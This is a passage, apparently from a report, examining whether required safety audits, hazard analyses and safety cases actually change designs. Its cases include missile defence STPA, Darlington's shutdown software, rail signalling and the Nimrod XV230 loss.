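Hutchinson and colleagues call the last of these "failing silently". An audit that fails this way is worse than no audit if managers respond to its praise by cancelling other checks. It is also an example of what Rae and Alexander call "probative blindness".

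Because all 44 cases ended in a major accident, the study can show how audits fail but not how often. A better way to find out whether inspections reduce injuries is to compare workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that were not inspected.

Hutchinson's other study, *Audit Masquerade*, examined 327 corrective actions, the steps that a company must take after an audit finding. The Safety of Work, a podcast on which Hutchinson discussed the study, summarised the result as a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. When the hosts asked whether audits make work safer, Hutchinson said that they possibly do, but that it depends.

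Corrective actions show what auditors asked people to change. An action may change the file ("update the training register") or the workplace ("fit a guard to the saw"). A large number of paperwork actions doesn't prove that an audit was poor, because a site that has already fitted all its guards may have only the register left to correct. To rule this out, someone would have to visit the same sites and look for physical hazards that the auditors missed.

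Software companies could apply the same test to their own audits by recording whether each finding led to a change in the code, the hardware, the tests or only the documents. If five years of audits had changed only documents, the company would have good reason to wonder whether its auditors ever examined the product.

### How far this applies to software

The Norwegian auditors had to judge how people would behave in an emergency, which no document can fully describe and which may change from shift to shift. Software is easier to check in this respect because every insulin pump with the same software version runs the same code, and an auditor can test that code or compare it with the requirements. A company could also invent the dates in its change records, but that is harder than inventing a contingency plan.

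Software is harder to audit in other ways, because a fault such as ignoring a decimal point isn't visible to an inspector the way a missing saw guard is. An auditor can't read a million lines of code during a short visit, so they may depend even more on the company's account of its own product. The Cambrian line's assessor depended on the supplier in this way when it accepted the supplier's substitute for a full assessment.

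Workplace and software auditors face similar pressures. A document is quick to check and easy to cite in a report, and the company can prepare it in advance. The findings about workplace audits are therefore a good reason to look for the same habits in software audits, but they don't show how common those habits are among people who assess medical devices or aircraft.

### The case for checking documents

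Some safety practitioners think critics expect too much of audits. Peter Bateman asked readers of *Safeguard*, a New Zealand workplace safety magazine, about Hutchinson's finding that audits rarely detect the early signs of a disaster. One replied that an audit belongs "squarely in the assurance realm" and that the people who know the work best should look for those signs. Another wrote that a competent auditor looks past the paperwork and asks for examples. A third agreed with Hutchinson and described older audits as box-ticking that gave a false sense of security. We can't judge what the profession thinks from a few forum comments, but the first reply makes a fair point. An audit that checks only whether procedures exist can do that job well, if managers don't mistake the result for proof of safety.

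Documents also help an auditor decide where to look. One of the Norwegian auditors called them "a sort of map" of a company's problems. An auditor with one day on site can't examine every machine. If the risk assessment leaves out the chemical store, or nobody has revised it since the company bought a new furnace, the auditor knows where to start. Insiders may already know about these gaps, but an outsider has few other ways to find them quickly.

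A missing file is also a warning, but a weaker one when many other files are missing. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems, of which 10 have a serious flaw and 70 have no safety file. Even if all 10 flawed systems lack a file, only 14% of the systems without files are flawed. If only 20 systems lacked a file, up to half of them could be flawed. Most products in the NHS today lack a file, so a missing one is weak evidence about any particular product. It would be stronger evidence if most hospitals complied.

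Regulators also have a practical reason to check for documents. They can find out whether a required report exists by asking for it, whereas proving that a product is dangerous may take months of tests and expert argument. If the law lets them stop a sale until the company produces the report, they can act before anyone is hurt. NHS organisations already have a legal duty not to buy products without the maker's report, but with no routine monitoring or enforcement, many apparently buy them anyway.

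The other failures take more work to detect. An auditor has to compare the file with the company's design records and the finished product to find a late or ignored analysis. A wrong analysis is the hardest to find because the file may be complete, on time and consistent with the product. Somebody has to question the assumptions in the analysis or try to make the product fail.

Auditors can't do this for every hazard, but they can choose a few without telling the company which ones. They might pick the row for a tenfold overdose in the insulin pump's file, ask to see a pump, and send it a command for 25 units, which only a pump with the dose limit would block.

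## What evidence shows that required analysis does change designs?

Some safety analyses have made engineers change their designs. The Sellafield designers started again twice, and airlines had to separate wires on the 737 MAX even though the wiring had never caused a crash. Similar accounts come from missile defence and nuclear power, where an analysis of finished software delayed a deployment or led to a redesign. These accounts are the most direct evidence, but most come from people who took part in the work or invented the method. Experiments and factory comparisons have better controls, but they measure things further removed from the design of safety-critical software.

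### Paths to an accidental missile launch

In 2005, the US Missile Defense Agency was preparing to deploy a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The system connected warning radars, ships, command software and ground-based interceptors, many of which had begun as separate projects. Each part had its own safety programme, but connecting the parts created new ways for an interceptor to launch by accident. The agency therefore had the whole system assessed separately. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) describes how the assessors used STPA, the method that treats accidents as failures of control.

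The assessors first diagrammed which people and machines commanded which others. For each command, they asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. If one of these errors could contribute to a launch, they searched the requirements, designs and test records for something that would prevent it.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor. Its control computer sends a "fire enable" command to let the launch station accept launch orders. The computer sends this command only if an operator has entered "weapons free" and the system has an active track, meaning an object that it still counts as a possible target. Operators can set tracks to expire after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed hit. If an operator switches off all three options, old tracks stay active indefinitely. Anyone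 who then enters "weapons free" by mistake will enable the launch station at once, even if there is no threat.

This can happen without anything breaking, and the requirements looked straightforward. The assessors in the example learnt how tracks expire only by interviewing the developers. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives another example from the same fictional system. The commands to enable and disable firing travel on different channels. If the system mistakes a friendly object for a threat and then corrects itself, the "enable" command may arrive after the "disable" command and leave the launch station ready to fire.

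Leveson's lecture slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019) give the result for the real system. Two people who did not know the system worked on it for five months and found so many paths to an accidental launch that deployment slipped by six months. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) reports that earlier analyses, including extensive ones of the individual parts, had missed some of these paths. That makes it less likely that the agency would have found them anyway.

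If the slides are right, ten person-months of analysis delayed a national weapons programme by half a year. That claim calls for some caution, because Leveson invented STPA and Pereira and colleagues don't mention a delay. They report that the agency used the results to decide which risks to accept and to plan how to reduce others. They don't name any outside rule that required the assessment. Under their method, recommendations can include hardware or software changes, new test procedures, and workarounds for operators. The delay is good evidence that somebody took the findings seriously, but it doesn't show how many of the findings led to software changes.

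### Findings that an admiral rejected

The same slides describe a case with a different outcome, in which US Navy escort vessels with a computerised positioning system collided with each other twice during tests. Leveson's team analysed both collisions and then the whole system, and found possible accidents that the Navy's fault trees and FMEA had missed. An admiral rejected the findings, saying the Navy had used numerical risk analysis for 40 years "and it works just fine". Within two months of the system entering service, there was a collision with a submarine. Leveson writes that the team had described that scenario.

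This case fits the outcome "in time but ignored", which none of the four software accidents clearly showed. The account comes only from the side that lost the argument and then turned out to be right. The match is also less impressive if the team's list of possible accidents was long, since a long list has a good chance of including the next one. Still, the admiral's reason was weak, because two collisions in testing were already a sign that the existing analysis had missed something.

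### Safe software that still had to change

Canada's nuclear regulator had more power over the software at the Darlington power station in Ontario. In 1982, the station's owner, Ontario Hydro, decided to have computers make all emergency shutdown decisions, which no Canadian nuclear plant had done before. Ontario Hydro developed two independent shutdown systems with AECL, which also made the Therac-25.

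According to *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011), when the station was ready to open in the late 1980s, its software was complete and had been rigorously tested, but the written requirements were not detailed enough. The regulator had never judged a safety system of this kind and asked the computer scientist Dave Parnas for advice.

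Under Parnas's scheme, the companies wrote a mathematically precise description of how each shutdown system should behave. One team of analysts then made tables of what each piece of the finished code did with its inputs. A second, independent team compared these tables with the description and worked out whether each difference would affect the system's behaviour. The companies went through the results with the regulator in a meeting led by an independent consultant.

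The regulator was satisfied that the software would work safely and approved the first licence in 1990. But the licence was temporary and allowed no changes to the shutdown software. The regulator thought it would be hard to judge any change without repeating the whole comparison, so it gave Ontario Hydro several years to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it.

The redesign went deep into the structure of the code:

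- Engineers listed the changes they thought likely in future and confined each one to a single module.
- They wrote the requirements and the design as mathematical tables, so that they could check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, in two smaller steps.
- Each piece of code had to read all its inputs first, then do its calculations, then produce its outputs, because this order is much easier to verify.
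- For fixed values that might need adjusting, they verified a whole range at once. A later adjustment within the range needed no new verification.

This was a large job. The computer for one of the two systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 40,000 lines of code, including comments, according to Lawford and Wassyng.

The link between the required review and the new design is unusually clear here because the regulator ordered the redesign as a result of the review. Wassyng and colleagues took part in the work and consider the new approach very successful, but the evidence that the regulator ordered it doesn't depend on their opinion. The regulator ordered the redesign because, although it accepted that the existing software was safe, it doubted that anyone could show the same for a modified version. A correct hazard analysis of the original code might never have raised this problem.

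The first review was extremely costly because the station was ready to run but had to wait for it. For the redesign, the company and the regulator agreed on the process in advance. The regulator then picked a "slice" of the software and went through it with the developers, who had to get all of the software right because they could not predict which slice it would pick. This is similar to checking a few rows of the insulin pump's risk file without warning. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this kind of review to other regulators, provided that those regulators have already checked the people and the process.

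Ontario Hydro's new procedures also gave engineers the reason for each step. Many software engineers criticised this at the time because they thought a standard should contain only instructions.

### Experiments on recorded reasons

One experiment supports Ontario Hydro on this point. *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2010) compared design decisions made with and without a record of the reasons for earlier ones. When the requirements changed, both individuals and teams made more effective decisions with this record.

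For the insulin pump, the record might explain that the dose limit is in the pump so that a fault in the phone app cannot affect it. An engineer who later wants to save memory by moving the limit to the app would then know that this would remove that protection. So a document written too late to influence the first version could still improve the second, as long as it gives the real reasons.

The experiment measured the quality of decisions about software structure, not the safety of a product. Falessi and colleagues also acknowledge that experimenters prefer closed settings with few variables, while designers of large systems doubt that the results apply to software that has to last for years.

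In another of their experiments, groups wrote scenarios for testing a proposed design, and the quality of the scenarios did not rise in proportion to group size. A company that doubles the number of people at a hazard meeting shouldn't expect twice as good an analysis.

### Longer lists of hazards

More experiments have compared hazard analysis methods with each other. In the student experiment on fault trees, FMEA and STPA, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, with two hours per task.

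| Method | Share of all the requirements written | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The shares in the first column add up to 100%. They measure how much each method contributed to what the students wrote, not how many of the real dangers it revealed. STPA's lead over FMEA also shrinks after adjusting for the extra time it took. Per hour, the students produced about 23% of the total with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. Each average comes from only three group results, and none of the groups changed a design.

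Leveson claims in her slides that STPA took orders of magnitude fewer resources than older methods in every comparison that measured resource use. That claim is too broad, because the student experiment contradicts it, at least for beginners. Experienced analysts may be faster.

A nuclear industry experiment in the same slides is a better test of whether an analysis can find a real danger. Analysts applied several methods to a plant without knowing that an accident had already happened there. Only STPA found it. Two graduate students spent two weeks on the exercise. Hiding a known accident from the analysts is like planting an error for reviewers to find, so a success is meaningful evidence. But one accident isn't enough to show how often the method would find others.

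The slides also compare two analyses of a recalled medical device. A team of experts spent months or years on a version of FMEA and listed more than 70 causes of accidents. One person with less expertise used STPA for a few weeks and listed more than 175, nine of them related to the harm that had occurred. That person may have known what had gone wrong, which would have made those nine easier to find. Engineers had already analyzed a Japanese cargo spacecraft using fault trees and the other methods that NASA's standards called for. *Engineering a Safer World* reports that a later STPA analysis found all the causes in the fault trees and some new ones, mostly involving software and human error.

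A longer list of causes may not make a product safer, since the designers may have dealt with many of the extra ones already, but a single new entry can be enough to change a design. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a manual for the method, includes a table for a train door controller with a row for every combination of conditions. In one row, the train is moving and has an emergency on board. Opening the doors could throw people onto the track, and keeping them shut could trap people in a fire. No setting of the door controller solves this, so the manual suggests changes to other parts of the train: a way through to the next carriage and brakes that apply automatically.

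FMEA may be a poor choice for finding such problems in software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the French institute IRSN studied its use for complex logic, especially software, in nuclear plant safety systems and concluded that its contribution to regulatory assurance was "marginal". They compared finding the important faults to looking for a needle in a haystack, because software can go wrong in so many ways. They also examined several catastrophes and concluded that FMEA could not have helped discover the underlying faults.

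FMEA may still suit the sensors and circuits around the software, which have fewer and better-understood ways to fail. But a regulator that accepts FMEA as the main analysis of complex software could receive a very thorough file that has no effect on the design. *An STPA Primer* says that few of the traditional methods have been scientifically evaluated. The primer promotes STPA as a replacement, but the weak evidence for safety cases suggests that its criticism is fair.

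### Factories that must plan to pollute less

Some pollution rules require manufacturing plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but let each plant choose its measures. In data on just over 31,000 US plants, those under such rules cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by switching to a different raw material.

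The finding about pollution at its source is especially relevant to software. A plant that changes its raw material has changed the process itself, rather than adding a step at the end to capture more waste. This is like redesigning the pump instead of adding a warning. The rules required analysis and planning, and the plants responded with physical changes.

*The Impact of Pollution Prevention* measures whether those changes reduced pollution. It compares the chemicals that a project targeted with other chemicals at the same plant, and with the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemicals by 9 to 16% in its first year. Changing raw materials had a large effect, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. Safety engineers would expect this, since they rank removing a hazard above managing it.

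A planning rule that prompts effective projects can still achieve little if it prompts only a few. For example, if it led one plant in ten to carry out one extra project of average effect, and all the plants were the same size, total releases of the targeted chemicals would fall by only 0.9 to 1.6% that year. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, but a regulator would need the real one to know whether the rule was worth its cost.

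The main comparison also has limits. Researchers followed the same plants over time, which controls for lasting differences between them but not for other pressures that began at about the same time as the rules, such as a local campaign against pollution. The plants also report their own releases, so a plant that starts measuring honestly may seem to pollute more. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

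Companies that make software could have the same problem with their hazard logs. If a new rule leads a pump maker to search properly for hazards, its log will list more of them, and the pump may look more dangerous even as it becomes safer. Counting design changes would be less misleading than counting hazards.

Planning rules can probably also change factories more easily than software. A plant that wastes less of a chemical spends less on it, and the manager can see the saving within a year. A company that adds a dose limit to a pump pays for the work at once and may never learn which overdoses the limit prevented. The factory results make it more plausible that requiring analysis can change a product, but the effect in software could be much smaller.

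### Who could hold the product back

Where analysis led to action, someone could keep the product out of use until the findings were dealt with. Darlington needed a licence, the 737 MAX needed permission to fly again, and the Missile Defense Agency controlled its own deployment. But this power helps only if the person who has it is willing to believe an unwelcome result. The Navy could also have kept its positioning system out of service, but it went ahead because the admiral trusted the older method.

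Agreeing on the method beforehand may make such results harder to dismiss. Wassyng and colleagues found it very useful that the nuclear regulator and the company had agreed on how to certify the redesigned software. They say this was possible because the regulator dealt with few companies and could spend time with each. An agency overseeing thousands of products would have to put the same detail into written rules.

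The successful analysts also examined the product itself. At Darlington, they compared the code with a precise description of what it should do. The missile defence assessors traced individual commands through the system, and FAA pilots used a simulator to test a rare computer fault on the MAX. In each case, at least some of the analysts had not designed the product, so they had less reason to defend it.

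All three analyses came after the software was largely finished, so acting on them was slow or costly, as it was at Sellafield. *Engineering a Safer World* shows how the same kind of analysis could work before a design exists. Its example is an experimental robot that waterproofs the Space Shuttle's heat tiles and must not tip over when it extends its arm. A very heavy base would prevent this but could do more damage if it hit a worker. A wide base would not fit through a 1.1-metre-wide door. The designers then consider stabilising legs, which create two new hazards. The arm could extend before the legs do, or the robot could drive off with its legs still out. The designers turn each hazard into a requirement for the control software before anyone writes that software. Because this is a textbook exercise, it shows how early analysis can shape a product but doesn't show how often this happens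 in practice.

Published cases also can't show how often required analysis changes designs, because people are more likely to write about an analysis that led to a dramatic change than one that changed nothing. A fair estimate would need a large group of software projects chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The pollution researchers had such a group because the rules covered only some plants, while all the plants in the data reported their releases to the same national inventory. Rules for software also vary between products, and many have changed on a known date. But researchers have no equivalent public inventory of what companies changed in their products before release and which hazard prompted each change. Companies that keep proper traceability records already have much of this information.

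## Why are safety documents written after the design is fixed?

Hazards are easiest to remove early, and many safety rules call for engineers to start their analysis then. Yet the designers at Sellafield twice sent a settled proposal to the safety department, and AECL drew the Therac-25's fault tree after the commercial version was available. Carelessness explains some of this, but people also have understandable reasons to leave safety documents until late, and several can apply to the same project.

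### What a team saves by waiting

A safety document describes a design, and early designs keep changing. Suppose the insulin pump team needs ten working days to write up its hazard analysis, and the design later changes three times. The team would spend 40 days if it wrote the document at the start and redid it after each change, but only ten if it waited for the final design.

Waiting adds work only if the analysis reveals a hazard that requires a redesign. Suppose the dose limit takes three days to add to a sketch but 90 days to add to finished software. Waiting saves the team 30 days of writing, but the change then takes 87 days longer. With these invented figures, waiting saves time on average if the chance of finding such a hazard is below about 34% (30 ÷ 87). Engineers who trust their design will probably put the chance lower than that.

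The calculation also assumes that the company makes the late change. If the analyst writes "user training" instead, the company still avoids the 90 days, but patients bear the risk. Kelly calls such a document an "apologetic safety case". Developers use it to argue around a known weakness because they can't afford a redesign. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, repeated Kelly's example in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

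The team could avoid most of this extra work by making a rough list of hazards at the start and writing the full document later. The list might take an afternoon, and it could prompt somebody to add the dose limit. But this works only if the team treats the analysis and the document as separate jobs, and on some projects people schedule the analysis around the document's deadline.

### A final exam for railway signalling

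In *Misuse of safety cases* (2019), the engineers Weits and Stanghellini describe this problem in railway signalling, drawing on their own projects and those of colleagues. They warn that they simplified and exaggerated their examples and that the paper is "to some extent" fiction, so it helps explain how safety work becomes late but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Under the European rail standard EN 50126, safety work continues throughout a project and the safety case summarises it. Weits and Stanghellini call this a "push" relationship, because the work produces the document. In practice they often see a "pull", where the document determines how much safety work people do and when. Under the standard, people should begin preparing the safety case partway through the project, but the draft stays mostly incomplete until the end. In the last weeks before testing or opening,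 staff read through many emails and check whether anyone has changed a supporting document without telling them. They also chase missing test reports, and evidence that nobody asked for may not exist.

They give two main reasons. At the start, everyone is optimistic and happy to work from drafts and assumptions, so strict checks seem a nuisance. The customer also can't see much of the supplier's safety work and finds it easier to rely on the approval at the end. The safety case then works like a final exam. A supplier who doesn't know how hard it will be may do little to prepare, and any serious problem it reveals will cause delays and extra costs.

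Approval also discourages later changes to the design. Any significant change to the approved system means revising the safety case and repeating the assessment, and it is hard to say which changes are significant. Changing nothing is therefore the least risky choice for the project. In one example, a minor error in calculating distances made it unsafe for signallers to cancel a train's route in some situations. The project left the approved system alone and told signallers to cancel a route only when they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. This restriction stayed in place for a long time. As with the pump's training slides, people had to make up for a fault in the product, this time because correcting it could have meant repeating the assessment.

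Weits and Stanghellini think this becomes a vicious circle. Corrections pile up in a log, and different people find and record the same faults. The customer then finds it even harder to tell what state the system is in and relies more heavily on the next safety case.

The people who write rail safety cases are reportedly closely involved in the projects, so moving safety staff into the design office would not be enough to prevent late documents.

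### Documents that let work begin

A safety document often also serves as permission to proceed. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, call a document with this function an "enabling device". For example, a contractor might not be allowed to start digging until the client has a written risk assessment. Once the client has it, the digging can start whether or not anyone has looked for buried cables.

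Hutchinson and colleagues argue that such documents can increase risk. A written plan makes an assumption look more solid, and it can satisfy people's wish to deal with a problem without fixing it. In time, managers may focus on the documents instead of the danger, for example by tracking how many risk assessments are overdue without asking what is in them. Their theoretical paper explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

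The idea has an older source in sociology. In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders expect them. Having these procedures brings approval and funding even if they don't help with the work. When a procedure gets in the way, staff keep it separate from what they do. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of formal policy from daily work decoupling.

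Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The Norwegian companies that showed auditors false contingency plans were an extreme case, but even there, workers did some real safety work, which had little connection with the documents.

If decoupling is the main cause, the quality of a document should depend more on what the approver checks than on how dangerous the product is. This prediction fits the observation from rail signalling that people may skip evidence nobody requests. Decoupling also explains why a late document can seem satisfactory to everyone involved, since the company needed it for approval and had it in time for that.

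### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented example of a safety case that had become a formality is the one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force (RAF) patrol and reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board.

Fuel escaped into a compartment low in the fuselage and touched a hot-air pipe at about 400 degrees. The compartment had no automatic system for putting out a fire, and the crew couldn't reach it. This was not a software failure, but it matters here because the inquiry could examine in detail how three organisations produced and approved the safety case.

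The danger came from three design decisions, according to the executive summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air pipe in about 1969. British Aerospace connected a cooling system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Ministry of Defence did not make safety cases compulsory for military aircraft until September 2002.

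By then, work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

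Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If a fleet's true rate were one fire per 100,000 flight hours, it would still have about a 5% chance of flying 300,000 hours without a fire. That rate is 10,000 times the European limit for catastrophic failures in airliners at the time of the Qantas accident.

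The Nimrod's record was also less reassuring than it seemed. Fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to accept this as normal. By the late 1990s, the RAF was using the aircraft more heavily, and their age made them harder to maintain. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard, H73, that Haddon-Cave blamed for the loss. But it left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (without a risk rating), and H73 was in both groups. For many of these hazards, the only recommendation was a vague call for further work.

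Haddon-Cave found that each organisation relied on the others:

- At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
- The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge without enough supervision. It did not read the BAE reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the main handover meeting and approved the work without having read any of the BAE reports.

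Haddon-Cave recalled in his speech that the Nimrod safety case was handed over during a slide presentation. None of the engineers or aircrew at the aircraft's home base had helped write it, and very few knew it existed.

Budget pressure also contributed. The defence logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave's speech to the oil industry, quotes a former senior officer who said that by 2004, "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The ministry also planned to retire the Nimrod but kept postponing the date because the replacement aircraft was late. Managers would have had little reason to seek money to redesign an aircraft that the ministry kept expecting to retire soon.

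According to Army Technology, the project team's leader told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had mattered, and called the position of the fuel couplings near the hot pipe a "fundamental design flaw". This fits Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss, though both men spoke with hindsight.

If Haddon-Cave is right, a late safety case can still save lives. The Nimrod safety case came more than 30 years after the first of the three design decisions, but the RAF could still have modified the aircraft or stopped refuelling it in the air. The safety case fits two of the five outcomes, late and wrong. Being late made the work harder, but the assumption that the aircraft was already safe did more to prevent a correction.

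### Who writes the document, and for whom

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Teams routinely paid outside consultants to write them, and some of these consultants may never have seen the aircraft. A senior railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Outsiders can describe a design from its records, but they have little chance of changing it and may miss what a mechanic knows about leaks. They can still be valuable as critics, as the missile defence assessors were, if somebody with power over the product acts on the criticism.

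The intended reader matters as well. In *The artefacts of risk management* (2016), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), distinguishes documents that help people at the moment of decision, such as a pilot's checklist, from records that let somebody later judge or investigate what people did. The same checklist can end up serving both purposes. Power notes that, according to many studies, people put as much effort into creating a defensible record to protect themselves as into managing risk. Haddon-Cave also found that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and give the documents a "thud factor".

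A document meant for a regulator or a court may also leave out the engineers' doubts. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked about the failure of a single sensor, which is the kind of question a good hazard analysis needs. The question later became evidence in a congressional investigation. A cautious company could conclude that it should record such questions only after it has answers, but then the file could no longer help anyone who was still deciding what to build.

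Templates make it easier to write safety documents late. A good template reminds people of hazards they might forget and helps reviewers find information. But someone who knows nothing about the product can also fill one in. According to Haddon-Cave, the format of some military safety cases was so mechanical that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared them. In the insulin pump's risk file, either "user training" or a dose limit could fill the same space.

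Finally, the writers usually have to show that the product is safe. By the end of a project, a negative conclusion would be unwelcome because their colleagues have finished the work and the customer is waiting. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and that they tended to give the customer or designer the answer they wanted. This complaint is central to a long dispute about whether safety cases are a good idea.

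### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines what regulators use to decide that a system is safe enough. Hawkins summarises the objections she has made in several papers. She objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest (confirmation bias). They often start once the system is complete, when the argument can no longer influence it, and they may come to see the document as the goal.

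Habli and colleagues at York reject the strong form of the claim about timing, that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end. They are right, because the third design at Sellafield included the needs of the safety case from the start. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) also asks in its guidance for a safety case report that compares the strengths and weaknesses of the options before the main decision to buy.

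The York researchers have done less to answer the weaker claim, that safety cases often come too late. The rail projects show that requiring an early draft doesn't guarantee a useful one. Hawkins himself writes that current practice sometimes leaves the safety case until the end, and that ineffective safety cases greatly outnumber good ones. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the Nimrod inquiry found the faults it listed in "a significant proportion" of military safety cases. These are informed judgements rather than counts.

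Safety work other than safety cases is also done late. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson says that safety efforts in general start too late and concentrate on compliance. The late analysis of the Therac-25 was a fault tree, not a safety case. Abolishing safety cases would therefore leave much of the timing problem unsolved.

The York researchers take the objection about confirmation bias more seriously, and Habli and colleagues call it credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. But safety cases need to be compared with other ways of regulating safety, where an engineer with a compliance checklist also wants the product to pass. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The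 Next Accident Awaits*, an engineer who had used a safety case on a three-year rail project agreed that the bias was real but argued that it affects every kind of regulation.

Some of the disagreement is about the term "confirmation bias". In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), Peter Ladkin described its original meaning as believing something, acting as if it were true, experiencing the world accordingly, and ending up believing it more strongly. He suspected that much less of this applies to system safety than people had suggested.

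The Nimrod fits even Ladkin's narrow definition quite well, because people who believed the aircraft was safe treated each further year of flying as proof. But they believed this before anyone wrote the safety case. The analysts found and listed the fire hazard. The failure came later, when nobody finished assessing it and the project team rated it tolerable. Confirmation bias may explain that rating, but it doesn't explain why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read.

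To test whether the format itself does harm, researchers could give two groups the same pump design with several planted flaws, then ask one group to argue that the pump is safe and the other to find ways it could kill a patient. If the first group found far fewer flaws, Leveson's objection would be much stronger. If the groups did equally well, deadlines and commercial pressure would be more likely causes.

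Critics and defenders of safety cases both cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to make the system safe. But Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the military keep them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* similarly finds, for offshore oil, that Leveson usefully reminds readers of the limits of safety cases but doesn't show that they are ineffective.

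The two sides also agree on part of the remedy. John McDermid and Kelly, both of York, told the Nimrod inquiry that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of claiming the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. In Hawkins's newer method, developers challenge their own argument as they write it. Both changes aim to reduce the bias that worries Leveson.

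Leveson's criticism seems right about a common way of using safety cases, but it doesn't show that they have to be used that way. A safety case that begins early and includes a serious search for flaws can avoid both problems. The York researchers still have to show how often companies produce safety cases like that.

### The case for writing documents afterwards

Dave Parnas, who later advised Canada's nuclear regulator on Darlington, wrote a 1986 paper with Paul Clements called *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*. The paper argues that nobody designs software in a fully orderly way, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn important facts only after they start building, and everyone makes mistakes. A record of every false start would be of little use to most readers, so the paper recommends presenting the design as if an ideal process had produced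 it, much as mathematicians publish a polished proof without the failed attempts.

This is a good argument that a document need not follow the order in which events happened. An engineer who maintains the insulin pump needs to know why the dose limit is there, but it makes little difference whether the team thought of it in the first week or the thirtieth.

But Parnas and Clements wanted designers to write the documents during the work rather than at the end, and to treat a decision as made only once it was in the documents. They also wanted a record of rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, because a later engineer would probably think of the same ones. They proposed faking only the order of the work, so the reasons had to be real.

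A document written entirely afterwards can still be useful. The description of Darlington's shutdown systems came after the software was complete, but it still allowed the regulator to judge the software. In an experiment by Falessi and colleagues, recorded reasons for design decisions helped designers with later changes. Weits and Stanghellini note that the deadline for a safety case, although it causes trouble, forces people to finish drawings, test procedures and hazard logs that might otherwise stay in draft.

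Tornado IPTL's *Tornado MAR Safety Case* (2004), for two versions of an RAF combat jet, was written to record the "implicit" safety cases that the ministry deemed to exist on April 29, 2003, about ten months earlier. All later changes that affected these safety cases needed explicit ones. A written baseline is useful for this because engineers can't judge what a change affects if nobody has described the starting point. But "deemed to exist" is a large assumption. If nobody had examined a hazard before that date, writing up the old safety case would make the gap look official without filling it.

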